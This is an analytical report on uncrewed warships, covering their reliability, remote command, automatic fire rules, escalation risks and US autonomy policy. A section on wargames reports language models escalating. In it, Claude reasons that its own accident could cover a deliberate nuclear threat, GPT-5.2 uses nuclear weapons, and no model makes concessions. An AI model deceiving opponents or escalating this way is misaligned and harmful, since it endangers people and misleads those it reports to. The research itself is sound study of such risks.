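In 1997, a computer fault stopped the engines of USS Yorktown, a cruiser testing the Navy's Smart Ship equipment, which had allowed the Navy to cut the crew by about a tenth. The sailors still aboard took more than two hours to get the ship moving again. An uncrewed ship has to restart itself, accept a restart by radio or wait for help. If it stops 2,000 nautical miles from port, a repair ship travelling at 15 knots takes five and a half days to reach it.

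Most faults are more ordinary than Yorktown's. Filters clog, seals leak and salt water corrodes connections, and on a crewed ship the crew notices and fixes them. In 2021 Congress told the Navy that before it started developing large USVs, it had to show that engines could run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without anyone tending them. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) reports that six industry teams passed. Nobody could touch the equipment during a run, even for routine maintenance.

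By the same rule as for false engagements, one 720-hour run without a failure shows with 95 percent confidence only that the engine averages at least 240 hours, or ten days, between failures. A year at sea is about 12 times as long as that run. The last of the six tests took place on land in Utah, where the engine was not exposed to waves or salt spray.

The usual answer is to install spares. Suppose a ship has 20 essential systems and needs a 90 percent chance of getting through a year without losing any of them. Each system then needs a 99.5 percent chance of lasting the year. If every system has a spare that can take over, each unit needs only a 93 percent chance. As with spare computers for a central controller, this works only if the units fail independently, and dirty fuel, for example, could stop both an engine and its spare.

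Spares add weight and cost, but a ship without a crew has room for them. In GovCIO Media's account, the small USV was deliberately run on one engine for 48 hours, hundreds of miles from shore, which was a useful test of how it would perform after losing the other.

Uncrewed ships still need mechanics in port. *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific* (Stassis, 2026) quotes Captain Garrett Miller, who leads the group that brings USVs into the US fleet. He expects special squadrons overseas to operate and maintain the vessels, with contractors leading the heavier work. A navy's total need for sailors will therefore fall by less than the number it takes off the ships.

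### Fire and flooding

The US Naval Research Laboratory tested automatic firefighting on the ex-USS Shadwell, an old landing ship in Mobile Bay, Alabama, where researchers could start real fires. From the late 1990s to 2001, they worked on equipment that would let a much smaller crew control the damage from a missile hit, including sensors to find fires and nozzles to fill a compartment with fine water mist.

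The engineers also tried valves for the fire main, the pipe that carries water for firefighting. The valves detect a break from changes in pressure and flow. Those on either side of the break close without an order from a central computer, so the rest of the ship keeps its water. The Exocet that hit HMS Sheffield broke the ship's fire main, and the crew had to abandon ship after hours of fighting the fires with little water.

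In November 2014 a team led by Virginia Tech took a walking robot aboard Shadwell. The robot crossed an uneven floor, found overheated equipment with a thermal camera and put out a small fire with a hose. People told it what to do, and the fire was part of a planned demonstration, which was much easier than working in a dark compartment full of smoke and twisted metal.

Automatic equipment can also fail because a person has to start it. In July 2020 a fire destroyed the assault ship USS Bonhomme Richard in port at San Diego. The Navy's investigators found that the crew could have released firefighting foam by pushing a button, but nobody pushed it. They blamed this partly on sailors who didn't know the system and partly on poor maintenance. Automatic release would have solved the problem of sailors not knowing the system, but not the poor maintenance.

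Flooding and structural damage are harder for machines to handle. In April 1988 an Iranian mine blew a hole about 5 m wide in the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts. The crew fought fire and flooding for about five hours, braced the walls of flooding compartments and used steel cables to hold the cracked superstructure together. No machine can yet do this kind of improvised work. Pumps, remotely operated valves and watertight compartments can slow a flood, but they can't patch a hull or clear wreckage.

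A ship with a very small crew may have trouble even before it is hit. On the US Navy's littoral combat ships, built from the 2000s, automation reduced the number of sailors more than it reduced their work. The Navy planned a core crew of 40 for each ship and later raised this to 50. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the first ship's deployment to Singapore and reported in 2014 that the sailors slept about six hours a day, compared with the Navy's standard of eight, even though the crew was already larger and contractors did much of the maintenance.

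A navy can accept the loss of an uncrewed ship if it is small enough, rather than design it to survive damage. The medium uncrewed surface vessels that the US Navy is buying have no crew to save and cost about $40 million each, compared with more than $2 billion for a new destroyer. An uncrewed destroyer would be too expensive to treat this way, and no navy has yet shown that a ship of that size can survive serious damage without people aboard.

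### Defiant

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built the USX-1 Defiant to learn how much a designer gains by planning for no crew from the start. The ship is 55 m long and displaces about 240 tonnes, compared with about 9,000 for a destroyer. It has no bunks, kitchen or passageways. Naval Technology lists a top speed of 20 knots, a range of 7,000 nautical miles and room for 60 tonnes of payload.

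In Marine Link's *NOMARS Puts New Officers in Charge* (2024), Greg Avicola, who managed the programme, described how its software should divide the work. One program does the captain's job and another does the chief engineer's. If a rudder becomes sluggish, the engineer program sends the captain program information on how the ship now handles, as a human crew would by telephone, so that the captain program can allow for the change when manoeuvring.

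Reliability is the harder part. FW MAG's *Serco and DARPA launch Defiant the first No Manning Required Ship* describes a target of 90 percent reliability over a year at sea. If this means a 90 percent chance of completing the year without a voyage-ending failure, such failures must happen less than once every nine years on average.

The ship is still far from showing this. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the trials, gives the following record.

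| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The builders finish the ship. |
| 4 to 8 September 2025 | Defiant sails more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington state to Port Hueneme, California, its first ocean passage. |
| Mid-September 2025 | It enters and leaves harbour under automatic control, reaches almost 20 knots and practises refuelling at sea. |
| End of September 2025 | It reaches Long Beach after another 1,000 nautical miles. |
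| Winter 2025–26 | Engineers change several systems to make the ship more reliable and robust. |
| February 2026 | Defiant returns to the water. |
| March 2026 | Final acceptance trials of its improved navigation and machinery software are under way. |

Defiant had therefore sailed about 2,100 nautical miles in less than a month before engineers worked on it over the winter. DARPA has not listed the faults behind that work. Prototypes normally need changes after their first voyages, and DARPA may have planned some of these. But the ship's public record of ocean sailing covers only a few weeks, so it is little evidence of how the ship would perform over a whole year.

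Fuel also limits the voyage. Defiant averaged about 9 knots on its first passage. At that speed, a ship with a range of 7,000 nautical miles would use up its fuel in about 32 days, so it would need around 11 refuellings in a year of steady travel. A ship that drifted while it listened for submarines would need fewer.

When a normal warship refuels at sea, its sailors haul in the hose and connect it. DARPA's *Automated fueling-at-sea test completed for unmanned surface vehicle program* (2024) describes the first trial of a probe that connects without them. Observers were aboard the receiving ship, the USV Ranger, but didn't take part. In September 2025, Defiant repeated the exercise with nobody aboard. The team pumped water instead of fuel, and the supplying ship still needed people to pass the line and the probe.

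Work on Defiant's power supply continued through 2026. Daigle (2026), in *USX-1 Defiant USV chosen as platform for KARNO power-gen sea trial*, reports that four low-maintenance generators will go to sea on the ship in 2027. In November the boat company Arc announced that it would supply a new electrical system that can isolate and recover from faults by itself. An operator will also be able to start the system's high-voltage equipment remotely, which used to require a technician.

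Arc's announcement, in Seapower Magazine's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), says that Defiant can stay at sea for up to 90 days, whereas DARPA says the ship is designed for up to a year. The shorter figure may refer to a particular kind of mission or be a more cautious estimate.

### Commanding a ship from ashore

Distance adds little delay by itself. A geostationary satellite stays 35,786 km above the equator, so a signal that goes up and comes down travels about 72,000 km and takes 0.24 seconds. Sending the ship's picture of a contact to an operator ashore and returning the answer therefore adds about half a second, or a little more with processing. Satellites in low orbits add much less.

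The table compares this with the time for approval. It is for the 850 m/s missile, detected at 25 km, and a ship that takes two seconds to prepare its shot. The operator takes 15 seconds to decide, which is Prengaman and colleagues' figure for a manual decision.

| What the ship waits for | Total delay | First intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 s | 12.0 km |
| A satellite round trip with no human decision | 2.5 s | 11.8 km |
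| A satellite round trip and a ready operator | 17.5 s | 5.2 km |
| The same, with an operator who is busy for the first 15 seconds | 32.5 s | none |

The satellite delay brings the intercept about 200 m closer to the ship, and the operator's delay brings it more than 6 km closer. An operator ashore may also be responsible for several ships. If each ship needs a decision every five minutes on average and each decision takes 20 seconds, the queue formula used earlier for a busy officer gives an average response time of 30 seconds with five ships and 60 seconds with ten. With 15 ships, the queue grows without limit. Assigning more ships to each operator reduces the number of operators needed, but it leaves less time for approval.

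A half-second delay matters more for aiming, because a boat crossing at 40 knots moves about 10 m in that time and the firing ship is rolling as well. A computer on board therefore has to aim the gun, although an operator ashore can choose the target.

BAE Systems, a British arms company, used this division of work in a trial reported in November 2026. According to Naval Today, the company put its control system on a 14 m fast boat that was not designed to sail by itself. In the first test, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat and chased it. In the second, an operator identified the target as a threat and authorised the engagement. The system then aimed and fired from about 1 km away, and could fire only at the target the operator had approved.

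BAE says the gun hit directly at that range, while a former Royal Marine firing by hand had to come within about 500 m to do the same. The company ran the trial itself and compared its system with only one person, so the result is best treated as a demonstration. The trial also measured accuracy, which doesn't help if the operator has approved the wrong boat. The operator should at least have had time to look, since a boat at 40 knots takes almost 50 seconds to cover 1 km.

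The US Navy directed a larger attack from ashore in September 2025, when it sank the retired frigate USS Simpson in the Atlantic at the end of an exercise. Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026) reports that the littoral combat ship USS Cooperstown launched four flying drones and one USV against the Simpson. They made three strikes, and other live fire helped to sink the frigate. The officer who coordinated the drones was in an operations center ashore, where staff commanded most of the exercise.

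Simpson was an empty ship that could not move away or shoot back, and everyone knew her identity, so the sinking tested the attackers' organisation more than their judgement. Commanders stopped most drone flights for a few days because they suspected interference with communications, and they cut other flights short to keep drones away from crewed aircraft. Nobody aboard Cooperstown specialised in robotics, and the Navy now thinks a future ship could benefit from an officer in charge of the drones.

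Companies have shown that people ashore can run several boats for long periods. Marine Link reports that Saronic, an American builder of uncrewed boats, kept eight of its Corsairs more than 70 nautical miles offshore and controlled them around the clock from a center on land. Some of its operators worked from support boats nearby, so this didn't fully test remote command.

The same type of boat has been used in combat. Small Wars Journal's *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (2026) quotes a CENTCOM announcement that three Corsairs hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base in July 2026. CENTCOM called this the first American use of sea drones in combat. Planners knew the building's position in advance, so the boats didn't have to tell a warship from a fishing boat. CENTCOM didn't say whether operators steered the boats all the way.

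### When the link fails

Engineers can measure how often a satellite link fails in peacetime, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it will fail in battle. If a link works 99 percent of the time, an attack at a random moment has only a 1 percent chance of coming while the link is down. But an enemy who can jam the link will do so just before attacking.

Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what the ship will do alone. Choices about where it goes are separate from choices about its weapons.

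| What the ship does | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to port or a meeting point | People can recover and repair it. | An enemy can remove it from the fight with a jammer and may be able to predict its route. |
| Stays where it is | The fleet knows where to look for it. | It becomes an easier target. |
| Continues its mission | Jamming doesn't stop it. | It follows old orders and can't report what it finds. |
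| Holds fire | It can't shoot a harmless aircraft or boat. | An enemy can sink or capture it. |
| Defends itself | It may survive an attack. | Nobody can correct a mistaken identification. |

The ship's control system must also determine when the link has failed. If the ship turned for home after every ten-second gap, it would rarely finish a mission, so a designer might set it to wait ten minutes. That is fine for navigation, but a missile flying just below the speed of sound crosses the last 25 km in 82 seconds, which is too little time to wait and see whether the gap is serious. If each shot needs approval from ashore, the ship can't fire while the link is down. The only alternative is to authorize the ship to fire before the link fails, as a captain does with Auto-Special.

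Removing the crew changes how likely it should be that a contact is hostile before the ship uses that permission. The earlier calculation, with 290 people on an airliner and 300 on the ship, put the threshold for firing at a 49 percent chance that the contact was hostile. If nobody is aboard the ship and only deaths count, the loss from a missed missile (M) is zero, and the ship should never fire to save itself while there is any doubt that the contact is hostile.

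A navy would also count the price of the ship. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. By that measure, a $40 million USV is worth about three lives, which puts the threshold at 99 percent. If its sensors and weapons double its value, the threshold is still 98 percent. A fairly cheap uncrewed ship near airliner routes should therefore usually risk being hit rather than fire at a contact it can't identify.

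The calculation changes if the ship is protecting people. An uncrewed escort may be the only ship able to stop a missile heading for a carrier with thousands of sailors aboard. M is then very large, and the escort should fire on much weaker evidence. The software would have to tell which ship the missile was aimed at, which may be hard when the two are close together.

An uncrewed ship that holds its fire can also be captured. In 2022 Iranian forces twice seized small American sail drones, first one near the Persian Gulf and then two in the Red Sea, and gave them back after American warships arrived. If an enemy seized a larger vessel far from help, it could take the ship's software, codes and missiles. Designers can make the ship hard to enter and have it erase its data, both of which carry much less risk than letting it shoot at anyone who comes alongside.

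Navies have published little about how USVs behave after losing contact. Boltflight's *U.S. Navy and Seychelles Coast Guard launch Lightfish unmanned surface vessel* describes a launch in February 2026 for which the organisers deliberately limited the connection in order to test control and navigation, but it gives no results. Results from an unarmed boat would in any case cover only its decisions about where to go.

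### Seahawk and the Theodore Roosevelt

In October 2026 the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that a carrier group had deployed with a large USV for the first time. The carrier, USS Theodore Roosevelt, left San Diego on 8 October according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, but The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* puts the departure in late September and gives the Middle East as the destination.

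Cao didn't name the vessel, but a person familiar with it told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that it was Seahawk, a 42 m trimaran built by Leidos. This fits Captain Miller's statement in January that he expected Seahawk to stop being experimental and join a carrier group (Fletcher, 2026, *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*).

Sailors from Roosevelt had practised operating Seahawk during a large exercise near Hawaii earlier in the year, and the destroyer USS Chafee had rehearsed refuelling it from astern. The builder says it designed every mechanical and electrical system on Seahawk to run for months without maintenance.

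The Navy hasn't said what Seahawk is carrying, though Cao told his audience to "imagine having more guns out there". Leidos delivered the ship unarmed in 2021, with surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. If it is still unarmed, the deployment is a test of keeping an uncrewed ship running with a fleet, and won't show anything about letting one fire.

Sailing with a carrier group makes many of the problems in this section easier to solve. Mechanics, fuel and spare parts are close by, escorts can keep boarders away, and the operator may be on a ship within direct radio range. By the horizon formula, an antenna 30 m up on a destroyer can reach one 10 m up on Seahawk from about 36 km away. If Seahawk scouts farther ahead to give the group more warning, it needs an aircraft or a satellite to relay its signals.

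### What navies are buying

Captain Miller expects the US Navy to have more than 30 medium USVs in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, up from about four. The U.S. Navy (2026) chose seven companies in May for trials at sea, and in September it ordered ten vessels each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026) reports that the first should arrive before the end of September 2027.

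The trials tested whether each vessel could perceive its surroundings, navigate under the collision rules and complete a long mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*. The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B* reports that the long mission lasted about 26 hours and covered more than 360 nautical miles, with a single instruction from the control station. One company, Birdon, didn't meet the requirements.

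A day without instructions is an achievement, but it is a short test for a ship meant to cross an ocean. The US Navy had asked for vessels that could carry 25 tonnes for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes just over four days. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* quotes the Navy's head, Admiral Daryl Caudle, warning against expecting Ukraine's success with drones to transfer easily to "5,000nmi of Pacific". At 25 knots, a vessel that only just met the requirement would need to refuel halfway across that distance.

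The next round of the competition drops the requirements for high speed and refueling at sea. Christopher Miller, the official in charge, said he wanted to keep enough companies in the market. Slower vessels can go farther on the same fuel, so the change may suit surveillance, but it suits escort work less well because a carrier group may need to move at 25 knots or more.

The orders may also run into familiar procurement problems. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that the Navy had researched such systems for decades but had limited success in turning them into programmes that deliver equipment. Two companies have sued over how the Navy chose entrants for the trials.

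General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of Britain's Royal Navy, expects the first uncrewed escorts to sail with its warships within two years (Thubron, *Crewless warship concept pushes autonomous naval warfare closer to reality*). The shipbuilder Navantia has offered a 75 m design of about 1,000 tonnes, with no bridge or crew spaces and with room for containers that could hold sensors or missiles. The company has given no price or construction date. Kongsberg and Thales are offering an uncrewed submarine hunter for the Type 92 project, but Shephard Media reports that the Royal Navy hasn't set a requirement or timeline for it.

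At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, China's state shipbuilder displayed the JARI-USV-A, an uncrewed trimaran with launch cells for missiles. It is about 58 m long, slightly longer than Defiant. There is no public record of how far it has sailed without people aboard, how often it has broken down or whether it needs an operator's approval to fire.

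## Keeping automated fire from widening a conflict

In the earlier formula for when to fire, the threshold is 50 percent if a wrong shot (W) is as bad as a missed missile (M). But near a rival fleet, a wrong shot may also start a battle. If the chance of that is 5 percent and a battle would be 100 times as bad as a missed missile, W rises from 1 to 6, with M still at 1. The ship should then fire only if the probability that the target is a missile is at least 86 percent.

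A missile that hits a ship can also start a battle. If it is just as likely to do so, M also rises to 6 and the threshold returns to 50 percent. So whether automatic fire makes a wider war more likely depends heavily on what the ship fires and at whom.

### Two ships and a false contact

Suppose two destroyers from rival navies are 25 km apart, close enough for each to detect a launch from the other immediately. Each has a controller that takes two seconds to act and follows two rules. It fires an interceptor at any incoming anti-ship missile, and it fires one anti-ship missile back at the ship that seems to have launched it. The anti-ship missiles fly at 306 m/s.

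Then a weather echo on ship A's radar looks like a missile 15 km away, coming from ship B.

| Time | Ship A | Ship B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Detects the false contact | |
| 2 s | Fires an interceptor at the contact and an anti-ship missile at B | |
| 4 s | | Fires an interceptor at A's missile and an anti-ship missile at A |
| 6 to 12 s | Fires two more anti-ship missiles | Fires two more anti-ship missiles |
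| 14 s | Fires a fourth. Its first interceptor finds nothing. | |
| 15 s | An officer realises the contact was false and stops the controller | |
| 16 s | | Fires a fourth |
| 84 s | | A's first missile arrives, unless B stops it |
| 86 s | B's first missile arrives, unless A stops it | |

The officer takes 15 seconds, the time Prengaman and colleagues assume for a manual decision. By then the ships have fired seven anti-ship missiles because of a weather echo, and the eighth follows a second later. The officer may need even longer, because from the fourth second on the display shows real missiles coming from B, which makes the false one much easier to believe.

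The officer still has 69 seconds before the first hit. If A's missiles accept an abort order, the officer can destroy them and radio B. The call and B's reply take about 20 seconds. B's captain then has to decide whether to believe the ship that has just attacked. If the missiles flew at 850 m/s, the first would arrive 16 seconds after the officer understood the mistake, before B could answer.

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) call a step like A's first launch accidental escalation, because nobody meant to take it. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but doesn't know it is crossing the other side's red line. Horowitz and his colleagues know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions. That record is reassuring, but in most of those cases people had time to hold back.

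CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports the fear that such exchanges could grow into "flash wars". According to CNAS (2021), scholars in both China and the United States have suggested that combat could become too fast for people to control, which would also make a war harder to end. RAND researcher Burgess Laird describes one way this could happen in his commentary *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He warns that a machine programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat a pause as a chance to attack. If ship A's officer stopped firing to end the fight, ship B's software could respond by firing more.

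Someone could also create the false contact on purpose. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a missile warning in Korea would probably pass through several automated stages before a person saw it. Each stage makes the warning faster, but also gives an intruder another place to interfere.

### Shooting down a missile and shooting back

Most of the danger in the example comes from the second rule, which returns fire automatically. If neither ship has that rule, A fires one interceptor at nothing and the incident may end there.

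Automatic return fire gains a ship much less than automatic missile defence does. A 15-second delay in launching an interceptor can let a missile through, whereas sinking the ship that launched the missile doesn't stop it in flight. If the officers take five minutes to decide whether to shoot back, an enemy ship at 30 knots moves less than 5 km and is probably still within reach. The main risk of waiting is that the enemy may fire again. An officer who is ready to decide quickly can limit that risk, so it is a weak reason to leave the decision to a computer.

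USS Saratoga hit the Turkish destroyer Muavenet by mistake in 1992. If Muavenet had had an automatic return-fire rule, it could have fired on an allied carrier. After Iraqi missiles hit USS Stark, Iraq said its pilot had made a mistake, and the US government accepted this explanation and didn't retaliate. A computer could have calculated where the missiles came from, but not that Washington would prefer to avoid fighting Iraq.

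Interceptors aren't entirely safe either, because they fly towards the other ship, whose crew may not be able to tell what they are. Some can also hit ships. In April 1988 two American ships hit an Iranian missile boat with Standard Missiles, which the Navy had built mainly to shoot down aircraft. If B's rule covered every fast object coming towards it, B might fire at A's interceptor, and the two ships could use up their defences on each other's interceptors.

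### Experts and language models in a naval crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested how people would handle a weapon of this kind. An early version of the paper covers 107 national security experts in 21 teams, and the final version covers 214 in 48 teams. The experts played senior officials advising the US president in an imaginary crisis near Taiwan in 2026. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group, and someone on one of the boats has fired at a helicopter.

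The group has a new AI system that links all its ships' defences. It can fire by itself or wait for a person, and according to the briefing it is 25 to 30 percent more effective when it fires by itself. Some teams learn that it assesses threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, and others learn that it does so 95 to 99 percent of the time. The researchers also vary how well the crew is trained. Each team then chooses firing orders, which range from holding fire at all costs to letting the AI pick targets and shoot.

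In the second half, a destroyer using the system fires on the militia boats and kills many people, whatever the team ordered. China then either moves to control the sea and air around Taiwan, or protests and pulls its boats back. The team then chooses how to respond.

The researchers gave the same game to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One model wrote the discussion for a team of six and then made the team's choices. In the early version, GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on eight. Both models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-3.5 also chose fully automatic fire more often than they did, while GPT-4 tended to let the AI pick targets and a person shoot. The share of games with an order to fire at the Chinese boats was about 23 percentage points higher for GPT-3.5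 than for GPT-4.

Adding the president's instructions, which put protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the boats. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices.

In the early results, the AI's accuracy changed the models' choices, but its effect on the experts' choices was too small to be statistically clear. Accuracy should have mattered a great deal, because the scenario mentions hundreds of incidents in three days. If there were 300 and accuracy means the share of incidents the system judges correctly, a 99 percent accurate system would make three mistakes and an 85 percent accurate one would make 45.

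The game can't show how likely such a misfire is, because the researchers wrote it into the story. The system also fires at boats with people aboard, so the result is weak evidence about a system that only shoots down missiles. The measure of aggression is also very broad, since it includes gathering foreign intelligence and any order that has a person both choose the target and decide whether to fire.

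### What later models did

OpenAI has since replaced the models in that study. They belong to the same generation as the five models that *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested in the role of national leaders. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 nuclear crisis games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The games included accidents similar to the false contact. Occasionally the program replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew, so the opponent had no way to tell the accident from an attack. This happened at least once in 86 percent of the games. In one case, Claude reasoned that its own accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 twice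 reached all-out nuclear war because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

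Two other studies suggest the set-up of a game may explain some of this. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) cut a model's average escalation score by 57 percent by telling it to write down ways of reducing risk before it acted. They tested only one small model and didn't measure whether the countries it played achieved their aims. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found that their AI players avoided war until one side was told to settle a border dispute on its own terms. They ran only a few games and say they can't tell which part of their design made the difference.

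These models are closer to the software the US Navy plans to use to advise fleet commanders than to software that controls a ship's weapons, which none of them does. Those commanders may have to decide whether to switch on automatic fire or to retaliate. A navy would need to test such software with the goals and options the software would have in use, since rewording an instruction may change its advice.

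### RAND's game with machines on both sides

Yuna Wong and her colleagues ran a wargame for RAND's report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future conflict in which China was the strongest power in the region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it. All four countries had autonomous weapons, and the speed of these weapons led to unintended escalation in the game.

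Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much freedom their machines had. That could work as a threat, because a government that gives up control of its weapons can't easily back down. But a captain who switches on automatic defence may only want to protect the ship, and a rival who notices could mistakenly think the ship is preparing to attack.

This was a single exploratory game, and its designers had to imagine how the future weapons would behave. The game shows how machine speed might cause escalation, but not how often. RAND recommends playing more scenarios.

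### Could automatic defence make war less likely?

A captain who trusts the ship's defences can wait to see whether a suspicious ship fires. In the earlier example of two 850 m/s missiles arriving together, lengthening the delay from 10 to 25 seconds cut the chance of stopping both from 92 to 49 percent. A captain with the slower defence has a much stronger reason to sink the suspicious ship before it fires. Horowitz and colleagues similarly expect that some uses of automation could give leaders more time in a crisis.

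The other side may see the same defence as cover for an attack. Laird thinks Russia would see American autonomous weapons this way because missile defences would back them. He also expects fast weapons to make each side fear being hit first. The calming effect is therefore likely to be strongest for a ship with good defences but few offensive weapons.

Losing a machine may also provoke less anger than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it might kill 150 people and would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), she says this didn't last in their game, and that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

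Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that governments would be more willing to start small clashes if they risked losing machines rather than crews, and that these clashes could then grow. Uncrewed ships could make clashes more frequent while also making each one less likely to lead to war. If each clash were half as likely to lead to war but there were three times as many, the total risk would rise by about half.

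### Limits a navy can set

According to the Arms Control Association, a US commission's 756-page report supported autonomous weapons but warned of unintended escalation. The report devoted four pages to reducing that danger. A navy can build several limits into its doctrine statements without waiting for treaty talks. The table applies these limits to the two ships.

| Limit | Effect on the false contact | Cost |
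|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire only at incoming weapons | A fires one interceptor and no anti-ship missiles | The enemy may fire again before an officer approves return fire |
| No automatic fire beyond 10 km | A can't fire for 16 seconds, so the officer has just enough time to cancel the shot | Five shots at a real 306 m/s missile become two, and two at an 850 m/s missile become one |
| Automatic mode ends after an hour unless the captain renews it | None during that hour, but the ship holds fire if the echo appears later | An attack may come just after it ends |
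| One automatic return shot, then approval | The ships fire two anti-ship missiles instead of eight | Either missile could still start a war |

The first limit has the smallest drawbacks for the danger it removes, and it helps even if only one navy adopts it. If B still returned fire automatically and made the same kind of mistake, A would defend itself, and the exchange would stop at one anti-ship missile unless an officer chose to continue. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution similarly thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused or broke them.

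No one can stop two hostile fleets at once the way a stock exchange can stop all its traders. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, an American exchange halted trading in a key contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

Navies can agree in advance to avoid actions that might trigger the other side's rules for opening fire. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships. A modern version could also ban flying drones straight at a ship at missile speed.

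A hotline between headquarters is too slow to stop the first missiles in the example, but it might prevent a second exchange if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined.

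## Authority and responsibility for a wrong shot

If a warship shoots down an airliner under an automatic rule, investigators will want to know who let the computer fire and whether that person had the authority to. On an American ship, the Pentagon approves the type of weapon, and the captain decides when to use it.

### Who may give permission

A captain's authority comes from the president and the defense secretary through the regional commander, who can add rules of engagement for the area. The captain can't give a computer more authority than those rules allow. If the rules require a radio warning before the ship fires at an unidentified aircraft, a doctrine statement that skips the warning violates them, even if the combat system accepts it.

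American rules also give captains the right and duty to defend their ships against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A missile flying at the ship is a hostile act, so a rule that lets the system fire only at missiles is easy to justify. Intent is much harder to put into a rule. A TAO may infer it from an aircraft's course, radar and silence on the radio, and a list of speeds and heights is a poor substitute for that judgement.

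Only the captain or a tactical action officer (TAO) with written authority can activate such rules. Engineers who write the software and technicians ashore who advise on its settings can't authorize a shot.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon approves weapons under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in 2023. Both versions classify a weapon mainly by who selects its targets. The directive names no ships or combat systems, so the naval examples in the table are interpretations.

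| Category | Definition | Naval example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Aegis in Auto SM |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | Selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and stop it | Aegis in Auto-Special |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Selects and engages targets by itself, and no operator can stop it | An uncrewed ship designed to keep firing after it loses its link |

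The Department of Defense requires the designers of all these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. It also quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

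A captain who tests a rule, limits it to one area and switches it on for an hour may therefore have exercised enough judgement. But the phrase gives investigators little to judge a captain by. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that it has no agreed definition, and that "meaningful human control", which many campaigners prefer, is just as ambiguous. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response, including on accountability.

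Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts from this approval operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they fire at equipment and not people. It also exempts systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would cover automatic jamming of a missile's radar. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and a legal review, and their operators must still be trained.

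The limit to equipment matters in a strait full of small boats. A missile or an uncrewed explosive boat is clearly equipment, but a speedboat with four people in it is harder to classify. The directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary for the definition. Commanders may not use a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval, so a captain shouldn't assume that permission to fire automatically at missiles also covers crewed boats.

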